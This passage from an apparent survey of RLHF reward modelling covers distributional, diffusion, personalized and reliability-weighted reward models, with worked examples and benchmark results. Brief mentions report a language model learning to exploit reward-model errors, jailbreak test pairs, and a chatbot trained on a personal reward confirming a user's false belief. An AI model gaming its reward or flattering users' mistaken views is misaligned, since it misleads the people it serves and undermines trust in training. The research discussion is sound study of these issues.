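A low quantile also penalizes responses that are divisive for harmless reasons. In the college-aid example, showing the Pell Grant information is worth −1 unit to each high-income user and 10 to each low-income user. A mean-and-variance model that correctly estimated the mean of 1.2 and standard deviation of 4.4 would give the information a low quantile of −9.0, even though no user loses more than 1. A chatbot trained on that score would leave the information out, just as the pooled model did.

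Other rules penalize spread differently. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the score

−w × log(average of exp(−r/w) over the distribution),

where w is the weight of the usual RLHF penalty for moving away from the original language model. With a very large w this is close to the mean, and with a very small w it is close to the worst case. For a normal distribution it equals μ − σ²/(2w). They intend it to stop a language model from exploiting errors in the reward model, and caution makes obvious sense for that purpose. When the spread comes from disagreement between people, the same formula gives extra weight to whoever likes a response least, which is a decision about whose preferences should count.

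### One person judges both responses

Distributional preference learning has a structural limit that more data can't remove. Suppose all annotators prefer response b to response a, but half score a at 0 and b at 0.1, while the other, more generous half score them at 1 and 1.1.

The correct distribution for a is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and for b it is 0.1 or 1.1. If the model draws a score from each independently, a quarter of the draws pair a generous annotator's score for a (1) with a harsh annotator's score for b (0.1), so a wins. The model therefore predicts that 75% of annotators prefer b, when all of them do, even though both distributions are correct. With the correct means and standard deviations, the mean-and-variance version predicts only 56%.

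The loss doesn't account for the same person having judged both responses. To predict a unanimous vote, training has to make the spreads small relative to the gap between the means, so the fitted distributions can't match the annotators' scores. In effect, the spread measures how much people disagree about comparisons and leaves out differences in generosity that shift both scores equally.

Separate distributions for each response can also hide whether annotators disagree about which is better. Suppose responses a and b each score 0 with half of the annotators and 1 with the other half. Half of the annotators may score both responses more generously, with nobody preferring either, or half may strongly prefer a and the other half b. The distributions and the predicted even split are the same in both cases.

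The standard statistical remedy is to include the correlation ρ between an annotator's two scores, which changes the variance of their difference to

σ(a)² + σ(b)² − 2ρσ(a)σ(b).

In the first example, ρ is 1 and the two standard deviations are equal, so the variance is zero and the model correctly predicts that b always wins. Zhang and colleagues use a term like this in training. They estimate ρ as the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a tuned constant. This estimate is rough. If all the scores in the example were ten times larger, nobody would call the pair a tie, so the estimate would be 0 even though ρ would still be 1.

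*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) avoids the problem by learning a distribution over whole reward functions. Each function scores every response and represents one coherent viewpoint, and the share of functions that score a above b should match the share of annotators who prefer a. One harsh function and one generous function would fit the example exactly. But several sets of viewpoints often fit the same pairwise vote shares, as with the three summaries whose pairs all split 50–50.

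### Whose spread is it?

The model fits the necklace vote equally well if the standard deviations are swapped, giving the long response 0.5 and the short one 1.5. The predicted probability is still 60%, but the low quantile now favours the long response. Which response is penalized therefore depends entirely on which has the larger standard deviation, and that can't be inferred from the vote.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that comparisons can't fully determine the means and standard deviations. As in the scaled model, the zero point and the common scale are free. Even more is undetermined when each prompt has few responses. With n responses, annotators can supply at most n(n − 1)/2 vote shares, but 2n − 2 means and standard deviations remain unknown after the zero point and scale are fixed. Vote shares on a single prompt therefore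 can't determine all of them with fewer than four responses, and many datasets have two. The model has to rely on patterns across prompts for the missing information.

Fang and colleagues propose adding two yes-or-no labels for each response, which record whether its quality is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one. They prove that two such labels are enough to identify the mean and standard deviation of the response's quality. For example, if the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response has an 84% chance of passing the first and a 50% chance of passing the second, the mean must be 1 and the standard deviation about 2.

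The proof assumes that the labels and the comparisons reflect the same underlying utilities, but in the experiments the labels came from another reward model or from DeepSeek language models acting as judges. The resulting spread partly measures how hard it is to predict the labeling model's output, which may have little to do with how much people disagree.

The extra labels improved some results. The researchers trained reward models on MultiPref, the dataset that includes the necklace prompt, and tested them on two benchmarks. On RewardBench, accuracy was 71.7% for the Bradley–Terry model, 73.2% for the mean-and-variance model and 80.4% for a version with labels from one of the DeepSeek judges. On PPE Preference, the figures were 59.3%, 57.7% and 58.2%, in the same order. The RewardBench gain may come largely from the information about quality in the judge's labels, because the Bradley–Terry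 model was trained without them.

Fang and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of several responses and to train a language model. Choosing responses by low quantiles from the version with extra labels gave better results than choosing by higher ones. In training, the plain mean-and-variance model soon failed because the language model learned to exploit its errors. Learning a variance did not prevent this when training used only the mean.

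### Detecting disagreement in real votes

The 2023 experiments created disagreement by mixing two objectives. Zhang and colleagues instead tested reward models on the natural disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They had traced these disagreements to causes including length, underspecified prompts, format (20% of the MultiPref sample and 32% of the HelpSteer2 sample) and, in MultiPref, choices between two different refusals (20%). Most of these causes are visible in the text, so in principle a model could learn to predict such disagreements.

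The researchers trained several kinds of reward model based on Llama-3-8B and measured each one's accuracy and detection. Accuracy is how often the model agreed with an individual annotator. Detection is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair on which annotators agreed, so 0.5 is chance. For the Bradley–Terry models, the researchers treated a small gap between the scores of a pair's two responses as a sign of disagreement.

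| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority votes | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean-and-variance, 2023 loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean-and-variance, revised | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution of 1–5 ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

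A small gap between Bradley–Terry scores did not indicate that annotators disagreed, even when the model had trained on every vote. Language models used as judges also failed to reflect disagreement. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner in 73.8% of pairs that divided annotators and 73.1% of pairs on which they agreed.

The revised mean-and-variance model uses more of the information in each annotator's answer. It predicts a tie if the two scores differ by less than 0.5, a slight preference if they differ by 0.5 to 1.5, and a strong preference if they differ by more. Training matches these predictions to the share of annotators who gave each answer. The fixed cut-offs also set the scale of the rewards. The researchers added these features and the correlation term at the same time, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

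The 2023 loss gave accuracy not far above chance on MultiPref. The way the model was trained may explain this better than the loss itself, since Siththaranjan and colleagues found a model trained with the loss as accurate as a standard one, and Fang and colleagues found the two roughly comparable. Neither later group repeated the jailbreak test.

The best detector was trained on ratings of individual responses, which show the spread directly. Even so, its score of 0.648 means that about a third of the time it would rank a divisive pair below one that annotators agreed on. Zhang and colleagues used it to look for divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark on which a language model judges responses. They read the 50 prompts it ranked as most divisive and found that 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing. In all 21, the benchmark's judge had preferred the response that complied.

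#### Margins scaled by disagreement

A simpler approach keeps one score per response and makes the gap between two scores depend on how much people would disagree. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, had Llama-3 70B judge each training pair ten times. If v of the ten judgments favour the first response, the margin is

m = |v − 5| / 5,

which is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.4 for a 7–3 vote and 0 for an even split. The loss becomes −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m), which pushes the scores further apart when the judgments agree.

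Ten samples from one language model show how undecided that model is, but the model may be confident about questions that divide people. To test the result, the researchers asked three annotators to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs. On the 106 pairs whose prompts allow several good answers, the correlation between these estimates and the reward model's predictions rose from 0.572 with the baseline to 0.626. On the other 44 pairs it stayed at about 0.80. The sample is small, and the baseline was a downloaded reward model, so differences in training may account for some of the gain. The method also can't distinguish a pair that leaves everyone indifferent from one that splits people into two camps, because it gives both a small gap.

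### Diffusion reward models

Later researchers tried to learn the shape of the distribution as well as its width. Several models from 2024 predict either a normal distribution, a set of quantiles, or probabilities for fixed scores. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, argue that all three restrict the shape too much to represent a response whose scores fall into several distinct groups. This is true of a normal distribution but overstated for models that predict probabilities for fixed scores, because their distributions can have as many peaks as the fixed scores allow.

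One reward model uses diffusion, a technique best known for generating images. A frozen language model reads the prompt and response and summarizes them as a list of numbers. A small second network uses those numbers to turn random noise into a score, removing the noise in ten steps. Repeating this 32 times with different noise gives 32 scores, which serve as the distribution.

The researchers trained one version on 569,000 examples with ratings for up to 19 qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence, and another on 273,000 comparisons. Comparisons contain no scores, so the researchers assigned 0.5 to the chosen response and −0.5 to the rejected one. If similar responses are sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, this can produce a predicted distribution with two peaks, whatever the annotators' real scores look like. Both versions also draw the scores for two responses separately, so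 neither accounts for the same person having judged both.

The version of the diffusion model trained on ratings averaged 66.2% over six benchmark scores, against 62.3% for ArmoRM, which gives single scores, and 64.1% for QRM, which predicts quantiles. Wang and colleagues present this as a comparison with matched data and language models. But the lead over QRM comes entirely from one benchmark, RMB. Without it, QRM averages 64.7% and the diffusion model 63.9%. The best single-score model in their table, trained on much more data, reached 76.9%.

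Their most direct test compared the predicted distributions with the ratings that several annotators gave each HelpSteer2 response, on a scale from 0 to 4. The simplest baseline ignored the text and predicted the same overall distribution of ratings for every response. Lower numbers are better:

| Quality and measure | Diffusion model | Same distribution for every response |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, Wasserstein distance | 0.804 | 1.030 |
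| Helpfulness, Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.215 | 0.231 |
| Helpfulness, L1 distance | 0.907 | 1.012 |
| Correctness, Wasserstein distance | 0.846 | 1.019 |
| Correctness, Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.251 | 0.224 |
| Correctness, L1 distance | 1.006 | 0.994 |

The Wasserstein distance is how far the predicted scores would have to move, on average, to match the real ones. The other two measures compare the probabilities of each rating. On helpfulness, the diffusion model beat the baseline on all three measures, with a Wasserstein distance of about 0.8 points on the five-level scale. On correctness, the baseline was closer on the two measures that compare probabilities, so the diffusion model may have learned roughly how correct a response is without learning how the ratings are distributed. Even a perfect model would not have matched the real distributions exactly, because each consists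 of only a few ratings.

The diffusion model's output had several peaks more often when annotators disagreed more. For helpfulness, this happened on 37.6% of responses whose ratings differed by at most one point and 55.5% of those whose ratings differed by more. Ratings differed by more than one point on about 43% of all responses, so when the output has several peaks, the probability of such disagreement rises only from 43% to 53%.

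Wang and colleagues also tested whether the distributions lead to better decisions. Leaving out the 30% of RMB cases where the model was least certain raised accuracy on the rest by 4.6 to 7.3 percentage points. This may not require a distribution, since an ordinary reward model could also leave out the cases with the closest scores. When the model had to choose every time, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each mean score raised accuracy when choosing among 32 responses from 57.6% to 57.8% on questions with checkable answers. The largest gain in any setting was 0.4 points. Penalizing spread had a much larger effect on the 2023 jailbreak pairs, where the harmful response was often the more helpful one.

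## Reward models that take the annotator as an input, 2022–2026

A distributional reward model can estimate how divided people are about a response, but it would need information about a particular person to predict which side they will take. Researchers who train classifiers on subjective labels, such as whether a post is hateful, had already begun to give their models such information.

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, gave a classifier one output per annotator. A shared language model, BERT, turns each text into a list of 768 numbers, and a small layer for each annotator uses those numbers to predict that annotator's label. In one of their datasets, 18 annotators labelled 27,665 social-media posts for hate speech, with about three labels per post. The model trains on whatever labels exist, then predicts all 18 annotators' labels for any post and takes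 the majority.

Davani and colleagues tested their model, which predicts each annotator's label, on hate speech and on six emotions labelled by a separate group of 82 annotators. On all seven tasks, it predicted the majority label at least as well as a classifier trained on majority labels. Disagreement among its predictions also matched the annotators' actual disagreement better than standard uncertainty measures did. Inconsistent majority labels may partly explain these results. If three annotators find a phrase offensive and a different three don't, two posts with the same phrase can get opposite labels, and a classifier trained without annotator identities can only treat the difference as noise. Dawid and Skene also modelled each annotator, but to recover one correct label, whereas Davani and colleagues wanted to preserve the disagreement.

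*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the person deploying a classifier decide whose views count. A moderator might ask for a jury of six men and six women, split evenly between four ethnic groups. The system draws matching annotators from its training data, predicts how each would rate a comment, and combines the predictions. It repeats this with other juries of the same make-up to measure how often the verdict changes. It predicts each juror's rating by combining a language model with methods from recommender systems, which predict, for example, how a viewer would react to a film.

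On a dataset of toxic comments, the jury learning model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a classifier that gives one answer for everybody. Its error on the combined ratings was also lower, at 0.27 compared with 0.41. Eighteen moderators of online communities then chose juries of annotators, which had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the dataset would have supplied by default. Their choices changed 14% of the classifications.

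Both systems can predict answers only for people who labelled the training data. An annotator-conditioned reward model takes the annotator, or a summary of the annotator's past answers, as input. Because chatbots constantly get new users, such a model has to predict each new user's preferences from a few comparisons. Researchers have tried inferring a summary of the person's tastes, fitting personal weights on shared features, and assigning people to a few groups.

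### A vector inferred from past comparisons

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, make the reward depend on the response and on z, a list of numbers that summarizes one person's tastes:

P(this person prefers a to b) = σ(r(a, z) − r(b, z)).

A second network, the encoder, reads several of the person's past comparisons and produces a normal distribution over z. Training draws a z from that distribution and adjusts both networks to increase

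log σ(r(chosen, z) − r(rejected, z)) − D,

where D measures how far the encoder's distribution has moved from a fixed starting distribution. The networks therefore gain from a distinctive z only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. At deployment, a new person answers between two and eight comparisons from a fixed list. The encoder turns the answers into a z immediately, with no further training.

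The main language experiment used annotators simulated from UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores responses on several qualities. One annotator always chose the more helpful response and the other always chose the more honest one. The researchers removed the pairs on which the two agreed. A version built on GPT-2 predicted 74.8% of the remaining choices, compared with 49.8% for a pooled reward model and 49.6% for a distributional one. With four annotators, each following a different quality, the figures were 61.5%, 53.5% and 52.9%.

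The 25-point gain with two annotators comes partly from the test's design. The two annotators disagreed on every remaining pair, so a pooled model could do no better than about 50% when both supplied equal numbers of answers. An ordinary dataset, where people often agree, would leave less room for improvement.

Comparisons don't determine the scale of the rewards, and Poddar and colleagues also found that some values of z gave much larger rewards than others, which makes it hard to train one model to serve everyone. They therefore replaced a response's reward with the average probability that a given person would prefer it to other responses. This is again a Borda count, but it is computed for one person, so it doesn't mix different people's preferences.

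The encoder's uncertainty about z can also help decide which comparisons to show a person. In simulated robot tasks, choosing the comparisons expected to reveal the most about the person gave the same performance with half as many comparisons.

### Weights on shared features

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, and Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, independently proposed a simpler design. Everyone shares a set of features f_1 to f_d, which a network computes from the prompt and response, and each annotator k has a personal weight on each feature:

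r_k(a) = w_k1 × f_1(a) + … + w_kd × f_d(a).

Developers train the features and the weights together on comparisons that carry an annotator's ID. For a new person, they freeze the features and fit only that person's weights, using ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the features of the chosen and rejected responses. Bose and colleagues call the method low-rank because a few features and weights represent the full table of every person's reward for every response.

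Suppose training has found two features, usefulness and length. (Learned features rarely have such clear meanings.) Ruth and Carl both value usefulness, but Ruth likes long responses and Carl likes short ones. The long necklace response scores 0.4 higher than the short one on usefulness and 1 higher on length.

| Annotator | Weight on usefulness | Weight on length | Reward gap, long minus short | Chance of choosing the long response |
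|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 80% |
| Carl | 1 | −1 | −0.6 | 35% |
| Jean, fitted from eight comparisons | 1.1 | −1.1 | −0.66 | 34% |

If Ruth and Carl choose equally often, a model without the annotator as an input does best by always predicting the long response, which is right 58% of the time. Adding that input lets the model predict the long response for Ruth and the short one for Carl, which raises its accuracy to 72%.

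Jean, a new annotator, compares eight pairs of responses. In four pairs, the responses are equally useful but differ in length by 1, and she picks the shorter one three times. In the other four, the responses are equally long but differ in usefulness by 1, and she picks the more useful one three times. The weights that fit these choices are −log 3 on length and log 3 on usefulness, or about −1.1 and 1.1. The model's predictions for her are therefore almost the same as those for Carl.

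Eight answers give only a rough estimate. Someone with no interest in length would still have a 31% chance of picking the shorter response in at least three of four comparisons. If Jean had picked it all four times, no finite weight would fit best, because a larger one would always predict her answers slightly better. Developers can prevent this with a penalty on large weights. Bose and colleagues instead require each person's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, so representing opposite tastes in length takes two features, one that rises with length and one that falls.

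The choice of comparisons matters too. If all eight of Jean's had paired equally long responses, they would have left her weight on length undetermined.

#### How many annotators to recruit

Barreto and colleagues worked out how the training data should be spread over people. They bound the difference between a model's average loss on its training data and its average loss on the whole population. With m annotators who make n comparisons each, the bound is, for large m, roughly proportional to

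√((W/n + B) / m),

where W is how much the loss varies between one annotator's comparisons, on average, and B is how much the average loss varies between annotators. More comparisons per person reduce only the W term, so with a fixed number of annotators some error remains however much each of them labels. Recruiting more people reduces both terms. If W and B are equal, 1,000 annotators with ten comparisons each give about a third of the error of 100 annotators with 100 each.

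The bound is smallest with one comparison per annotator, but this doesn't show that collecting only one is best. The bound covers only how well the training loss predicts the loss on new people. Achieving a low training loss requires some estimate of each annotator's weights, which a single comparison can't give.

Their main experiment again used simulated annotators. The researchers defined 13 features of a text, such as its length and its number of adverbs, and had each annotator either like or dislike each one. They trained the model on UltraFeedback's 60,829 pairs and tested it on 500 new annotators. Given ten comparisons from each, the model predicted about 70% of their choices. When the researchers instead trained a pooled reward model first and then fitted personal weights on its internal features, the personal weights did no better than the pooled model. The method therefore requires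 annotator IDs during the original training as well as when fitting a new person's weights.

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better than chance when given the same ten comparisons in their prompts. Both models are from 2024, and few people choose responses by the number of adverbs, so this result is weak evidence about what current models could infer from a real person's choices.

### A few unlabelled groups

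If each person supplies very few comparisons, developers can assume that people fall into a small number of groups with one reward per group. Nobody has to label the groups. If a share π_g of annotators belongs to group g, the probability of one annotator's whole set of answers is

sum over g of π_g × (product over the annotator's comparisons of σ(r_g(chosen) − r_g(rejected))).

EM can fit this model by treating each annotator's group as the hidden quantity, as in Chidambaram and colleagues' version of DPO.

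At deployment, a new person needs to make only enough comparisons to identify their group. Suppose half of all people choose like Ruth and half like Carl. Someone who picks the short response in three comparisons like the necklace one has about a 97% probability of belonging to Carl's group. Three answers would leave a freely fitted weight much less certain. However, people with mixed tastes get a reward that doesn't suit them. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analyses this as a trade-off between bias and variance. Gordon and colleagues modelled individual jurors for a related reason, to avoid treating the members of any social group as if they all agreed.

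The number of groups is usually a guess. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) avoids choosing a number by learning a varied set of reward functions through lexicase selection, a method from evolutionary computing. Lexicase selection goes through the comparisons in random order, discarding the candidate functions that do worst on each, until one is left. A function that suits only a minority can be selected when the minority's comparisons come early.

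PAL (2024) is a compromise between groups and individual weights. It learns a few prototypes of an ideal response and represents each person's ideal as a blend of them. A response scores well if it is close to that person's ideal.

### Tests on real annotators

Bose and colleagues tested one method of each kind on choices by real people. Their first dataset was Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit summaries, which include an ID for each annotator, although the original reward model did not use it. They kept 40 annotators, trained on 20 of them, and gave the models 50 comparisons from each of the other 20. Their second dataset, PRISM, contains conversations with 21 language models by 1,500 people in 75 countries. They trained on 643 of these people and tested on another 643, with an average of fewer than four comparisons per person.

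The table gives the accuracy on new people. The two Reddit columns differ in the number of comparisons per training annotator.

| Reward model | Reddit, 100 comparisons | Reddit, 150 comparisons | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 60.0% | 64.3% | 61.0% |
| Inferred vector (variational preference learning) | 62.1% | 62.7% | 58.2% |
| Blend of prototypes (PAL) | 64.9% | 63.8% | 59.0% |
| Weights on shared features (LoRe) | 66.2% | 66.7% | 71.0% |

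LoRe did best on both datasets, and the other two personalized methods did worse than the pooled model in two of the three columns. On PRISM, PAL reached 70.8% for people in its training data but 59.0% for new people, so it had learned about individuals without learning to adapt to others. A competitor implemented the rival methods, all on the same frozen language model, and their inventors might have got better results.

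The Reddit results depend on the amount of training data. LoRe's lead over the pooled model fell from 6.2 points to 2.4 when each training annotator supplied 150 comparisons instead of 100. The annotators had labelled about 4,000 pairs each on average, so setting half aside for testing still left some 40,000 comparisons for training, of which the experiments used 2,000 or 3,000. A pooled model trained on all of them might have matched LoRe.

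The ten-point gain on PRISM is the best evidence that personal reward models help with real people. The gain is surprisingly large, since four answers can form only 16 patterns and so carry little information about a person. LoRe's accuracy rose steadily as new people supplied more comparisons, which suggests that the personal weights produced at least part of the gain. But the pooled model had to fit 4,096 weights to only about 2,500 training comparisons, so it probably performed well below its best.

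In a third test, Bose and colleagues simulated 1,000 new people by blending the scores of ten existing reward models. With nine comparisons per person, LoRe reached 93.3% when tastes were most varied, compared with 86.4% for the pooled model. That test favours LoRe because the simulated people's rewards were weighted sums of shared scores, as the method assumes.

All of these tests measure how well a model predicts choices that people have already made, not whether people would like the responses of a chatbot trained on their personal reward. Bose and colleagues point out that nobody can ask the people in an old dataset about newly written responses, and that the language models often used as judges tend to apply one ranking to everyone.

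Work from 2026 adds little on this point. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses low-rank rewards to build a jury that ranks candidate responses and picks one by a voting rule. When society's values change, developers can fit weights for new jurors without relearning the features. The paper uses simulated annotators whose moral views are meant to represent the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) studies classifiers, not reward models. It groups annotators by how often they agree and predicts each group's labels. It reports better results on several subjective tasks than either majority voting or a separate model for each individual, as one would expect when individuals supply too little data.

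### Habits learned as wants

These reward models let preferences vary between annotators but assume that all annotators err in the same way. Park and colleagues' theory uses one function for all annotators to turn reward gaps into choice probabilities. Freedman includes a rationality coefficient in the Boltzmann formula but sets it to 1 for every annotator. Researchers were meanwhile bringing separate error terms for each annotator back into reward learning, but the personal reward models described here don't include them.

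So the personal reward has to account for any consistent pattern in a person's choices that depends on visible features of the responses. Suppose Jean wants useful answers and doesn't mind long ones, but she labels in a hurry and picks whatever she can finish reading. She would give the same eight answers, and the model would fit the same weight of −1.1 on length. Testing it on more of her answers would not expose the mistake, because she would be in a hurry for those too. A chatbot trained on her reward would leave out useful details to save space.

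Poddar and colleagues tested variational preference learning with wrong answers by reversing a random share of the comparisons that the encoder received. With a quarter of them reversed, the method still beat the pooled model, and longer lists of comparisons made it more robust. With half reversed, the answers contained no information and the two methods performed equally well. But random reversals average out, unlike systematic ones. In the experiment with two simulated annotators who never agreed, reversing all of one annotator's answers would have produced exactly the other's answers, and the encoder would have confidently identified the wrong person.

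The researchers acknowledge that they are more interested in differences between preferences that may all be rational than in human irrationality. They add that their method could be combined with other models of how people choose.

Defenders of these models can reply that the models don't need to separate error from taste. A model meant to predict what a person will choose should predict that person's mistakes too. If the aim is to please the person, a chatbot that gives Carl short answers because he always picks them is doing well, whether he likes them or just chooses them out of habit.

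This is a good reply for matters of style, when the person who made the comparisons will also read the responses under similar conditions. A wrong guess about style does little harm, because Carl can ask for more detail.

Predicting a person's choices works less well when they would reject those choices if they knew more. PRISM contains factual questions as well as matters of opinion, including Liu and colleagues' question about who is president of South Africa. If someone consistently picks answers that fit a false belief, a personal reward model that predicts those choices accurately will score the false answers higher, and a chatbot trained on it will confirm the belief even though the person wanted the correct answer.

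The reply also fails when annotators judge on someone else's behalf. Stiennon and colleagues hired annotators to apply the researchers' standard for a good summary. Some of LoRe's gain on that data may come from predicting how each annotator departs from that standard. Those predictions are useful for finding and correcting the departures, but building the departures into the reward would train a summarizer to repeat them.

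## The return of per-annotator reliability to reward learning, 2021–2026

Personal reward models give each annotator a separate reward but no separate error rate. Crowdsourcing methods estimate an error rate for each annotator and assume a shared correct answer. From 2021, researchers began to build these methods into reward learning, first for video games and simulated robots and later for language models. Scale AI had already estimated its freelancers' reliability in 2019, but only to decide whom to remove, whereas the newer methods use reliability estimates while fitting the reward. Most of them again assume that all annotators share one reward, so they treat any consistent disagreement with it as error.

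### Video games and simulated robots

In *Batch Reinforcement Learning from Crowds*, Zhang and Kashima (2021) wanted to train game-playing agents from stored recordings, using comparisons by strangers known only by an ID. They suggest that earlier work on such tasks overlooked bad annotators because researchers recruited collaborators they could trust. Their model, Deep Crowd-BT, keeps the flip model from 2013 but replaces its list of scores with a neural network. It also gives each label its own reliability, which a second network computes from the annotator's ID, other annotators' answers to the same question, and the current reward model's prediction.

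The extra inputs help when each person answers few questions. In the experiments, nobody labelled more than 20 pairs. Even with an answer key, 20 answers from someone who is right 70% of the time estimate that person's accuracy with a standard error of about ten percentage points.

Zhang and Kashima tested the model with 2,500 simulated annotators, who gave the right answer 70% of the time on average and otherwise picked one of two wrong answers at random. On all four Atari games, agents learned faster with Deep Crowd-BT than with the plain Bradley–Terry model or majority votes, and on two of them, Seaquest and Enduro, they also played better. But each simulated annotator was equally reliable on every pair, so the experiments couldn't test whether the model detects which pairs an annotator is more likely to get wrong.

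Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, first combine everyone's answers to a question into one label, then fit an ordinary reward model to the combined labels. Suppose we code the two possible answers as 1 and −1. If the answers are equally common and annotators err independently, the covariance between the answers of annotators j and k is

(2η_j − 1)(2η_k − 1),

the same product that revealed the reliabilities of three annotators without an answer key. A method from 2014, the spectral meta-learner, uses the table of these covariances to give each annotator a weight that is, in theory, proportional to 2η_k − 1. For reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the weights are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, so the careful annotator outvotes the other two. To settle the sign, the method assumes that a majority of annotators share one reward.

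Chhan and colleagues simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 annotators, most of whom mislabeled 15% to 40% of pairs. The weighted vote was more accurate than a simple majority in about 90% of the crowds, usually by no more than four percentage points. Its advantage was larger when the annotators' error rates varied more. They then trained simulated robots on three tasks, using labels from two crowds of 15. In one crowd, the weighted vote was about four points more accurate than the majority vote, and robots trained on it did better on all three tasks. In the other, the two votes were about equally accurate, and the choice between them made little difference to the robots' performance.

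The main drawback is that every annotator must answer every question. With 15 annotators, the answers that produce one combined label could instead have covered 15 different pairs. Most existing language-model data are also unsuitable. Chhan and colleagues point out that public preference datasets typically lack annotator IDs, multiple annotators' labels for each item, or both.

The weights can also show when annotators disagree about the goal. When 11 simulated annotators judged a hopping robot on moving forward and four judged it on jumping high, the two groups' weights fell roughly on opposite sides of zero. The split disappeared after the robot learned to do both, because the two groups then preferred the same clips.

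#### Choosing whom to ask

Crowd-BT had used reliability estimates to choose annotators as well as to weight their answers, and researchers in reward learning also took up the idea of choosing annotators this way. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett and colleagues, 2023) assumes that each annotator's rationality coefficient is known, and selects the annotator whose answer has the highest expected value for learning the reward. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman and colleagues, 2026) also lets the system infer what the annotators are like.

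Developers can sometimes learn more from a less accurate annotator. Suppose they know that response a is better than response b, but not whether the reward gap is 1 or 2. An annotator with a rationality coefficient of 5 picks a 99.3% of the time if the gap is 1 and 99.995% of the time if it is 2, so developers would learn almost nothing about the size of the gap from this person's answers. An annotator with a coefficient of 1 picks a 73% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second, so developers would learn far more from several of this person's answers.

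### Dawid and Skene's method with a language model inside

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, apply the crowdsourcing approach to direct preference optimization (DPO), in which a response's implicit score is

c × log(its probability under the model being trained / its probability under the original model),

where c is a constant. The gap between two scores gives the probability that one response is better, by the Bradley–Terry formula.

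RE-PO treats the correctness of each recorded preference as a hidden quantity and assumes the flip model, with a reliability η_k for each annotator. Training then uses expectation–maximization (EM), with the language model in place of a list of item scores:

1. Estimate whether each label is correct. If p is the language model's current probability for the preference that annotator k recorded, the probability that the label is correct is w = p η_k / (p η_k + (1 − p)(1 − η_k)).
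2. Update the language model to lower −[w log p + (1 − w) log(1 − p)], summed over the labels.
3. Set each annotator's η_k to the average w of that person's labels.
4. Repeat with the new values.

Suppose the language model gives a recorded preference a probability of 0.2. If the annotator has a reliability of 0.9, w is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or 0.69, so the label is still probably right. With a reliability of 0.6, w is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.32), or 0.27. The language model has the same role as the classifier that Raykar and colleagues trained on radiologists' opinions. It contributes odds of 4 to 1 against the label, and the annotator contributes odds in its favour of 9 to 1 at the higher reliability or 1.5 to 1 at the lower.

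A label's effect on the gap between the two scores is proportional to w − p. Ordinary DPO treats every label as correct, so w is 1 and the label in the example has an effect of 0.8. Under RE-PO, the effect is 0.49 if the label came from the reliable annotator and 0.07 if it came from the other one. Cao and colleagues write that a very low w reverses the direction of training, but this happens only if the annotator's reliability is below 0.5. Above 0.5, w is always greater than p, so even a label with a very low w still pushes the model towards the recorded preference, though only slightly.

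Recomputing every η_k from the whole dataset after each update would be slow, so the researchers start all the reliabilities at 0.9 and, after each small batch, move them a tenth of the way towards that batch's average w.

#### One virtual annotator

The largest reported gains come from two datasets that don't record who supplied each label. Both use prompts from UltraFeedback. Cao and colleagues treat all the labels in each dataset as the work of a single virtual annotator, so RE-PO estimates one error rate per dataset. Christiano and colleagues used the same error term in 2017, but they fixed η at 0.95 instead of learning it.

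The paper justifies this by noting that a pool of annotators with different reliabilities has the same overall error rate as one annotator with the average reliability. That is true, but averaging discards the information that per-annotator modelling is meant to use. If half the labels come from people with a reliability of 0.9 and half from people with a reliability of 0.6, the virtual annotator's reliability is 0.75. If the language model gives a label a probability of 0.2, that label then gets a w of 0.43, whoever supplied it.

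The virtual annotator may represent an AI judge rather than people. The name of one dataset, llama3-ultrafeedback-armorm, suggests that the reward model ArmoRM produced its labels, in which case RE-PO was estimating ArmoRM's reliability. *SkillAggregation* also estimates the reliability of language models used as judges, but to combine several judges' answers. A flip model suits a judge that makes random mistakes, but if a judge consistently favours long responses, the language model being trained can learn the same preference, and the judge's biased labels will then look correct.

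Cao and colleagues tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares each model's responses with reference responses. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each model won, corrected for response length. IPO, SimPO and CPO are alternatives to DPO with different losses, and label smoothing treats every label as having the same small chance of being wrong.

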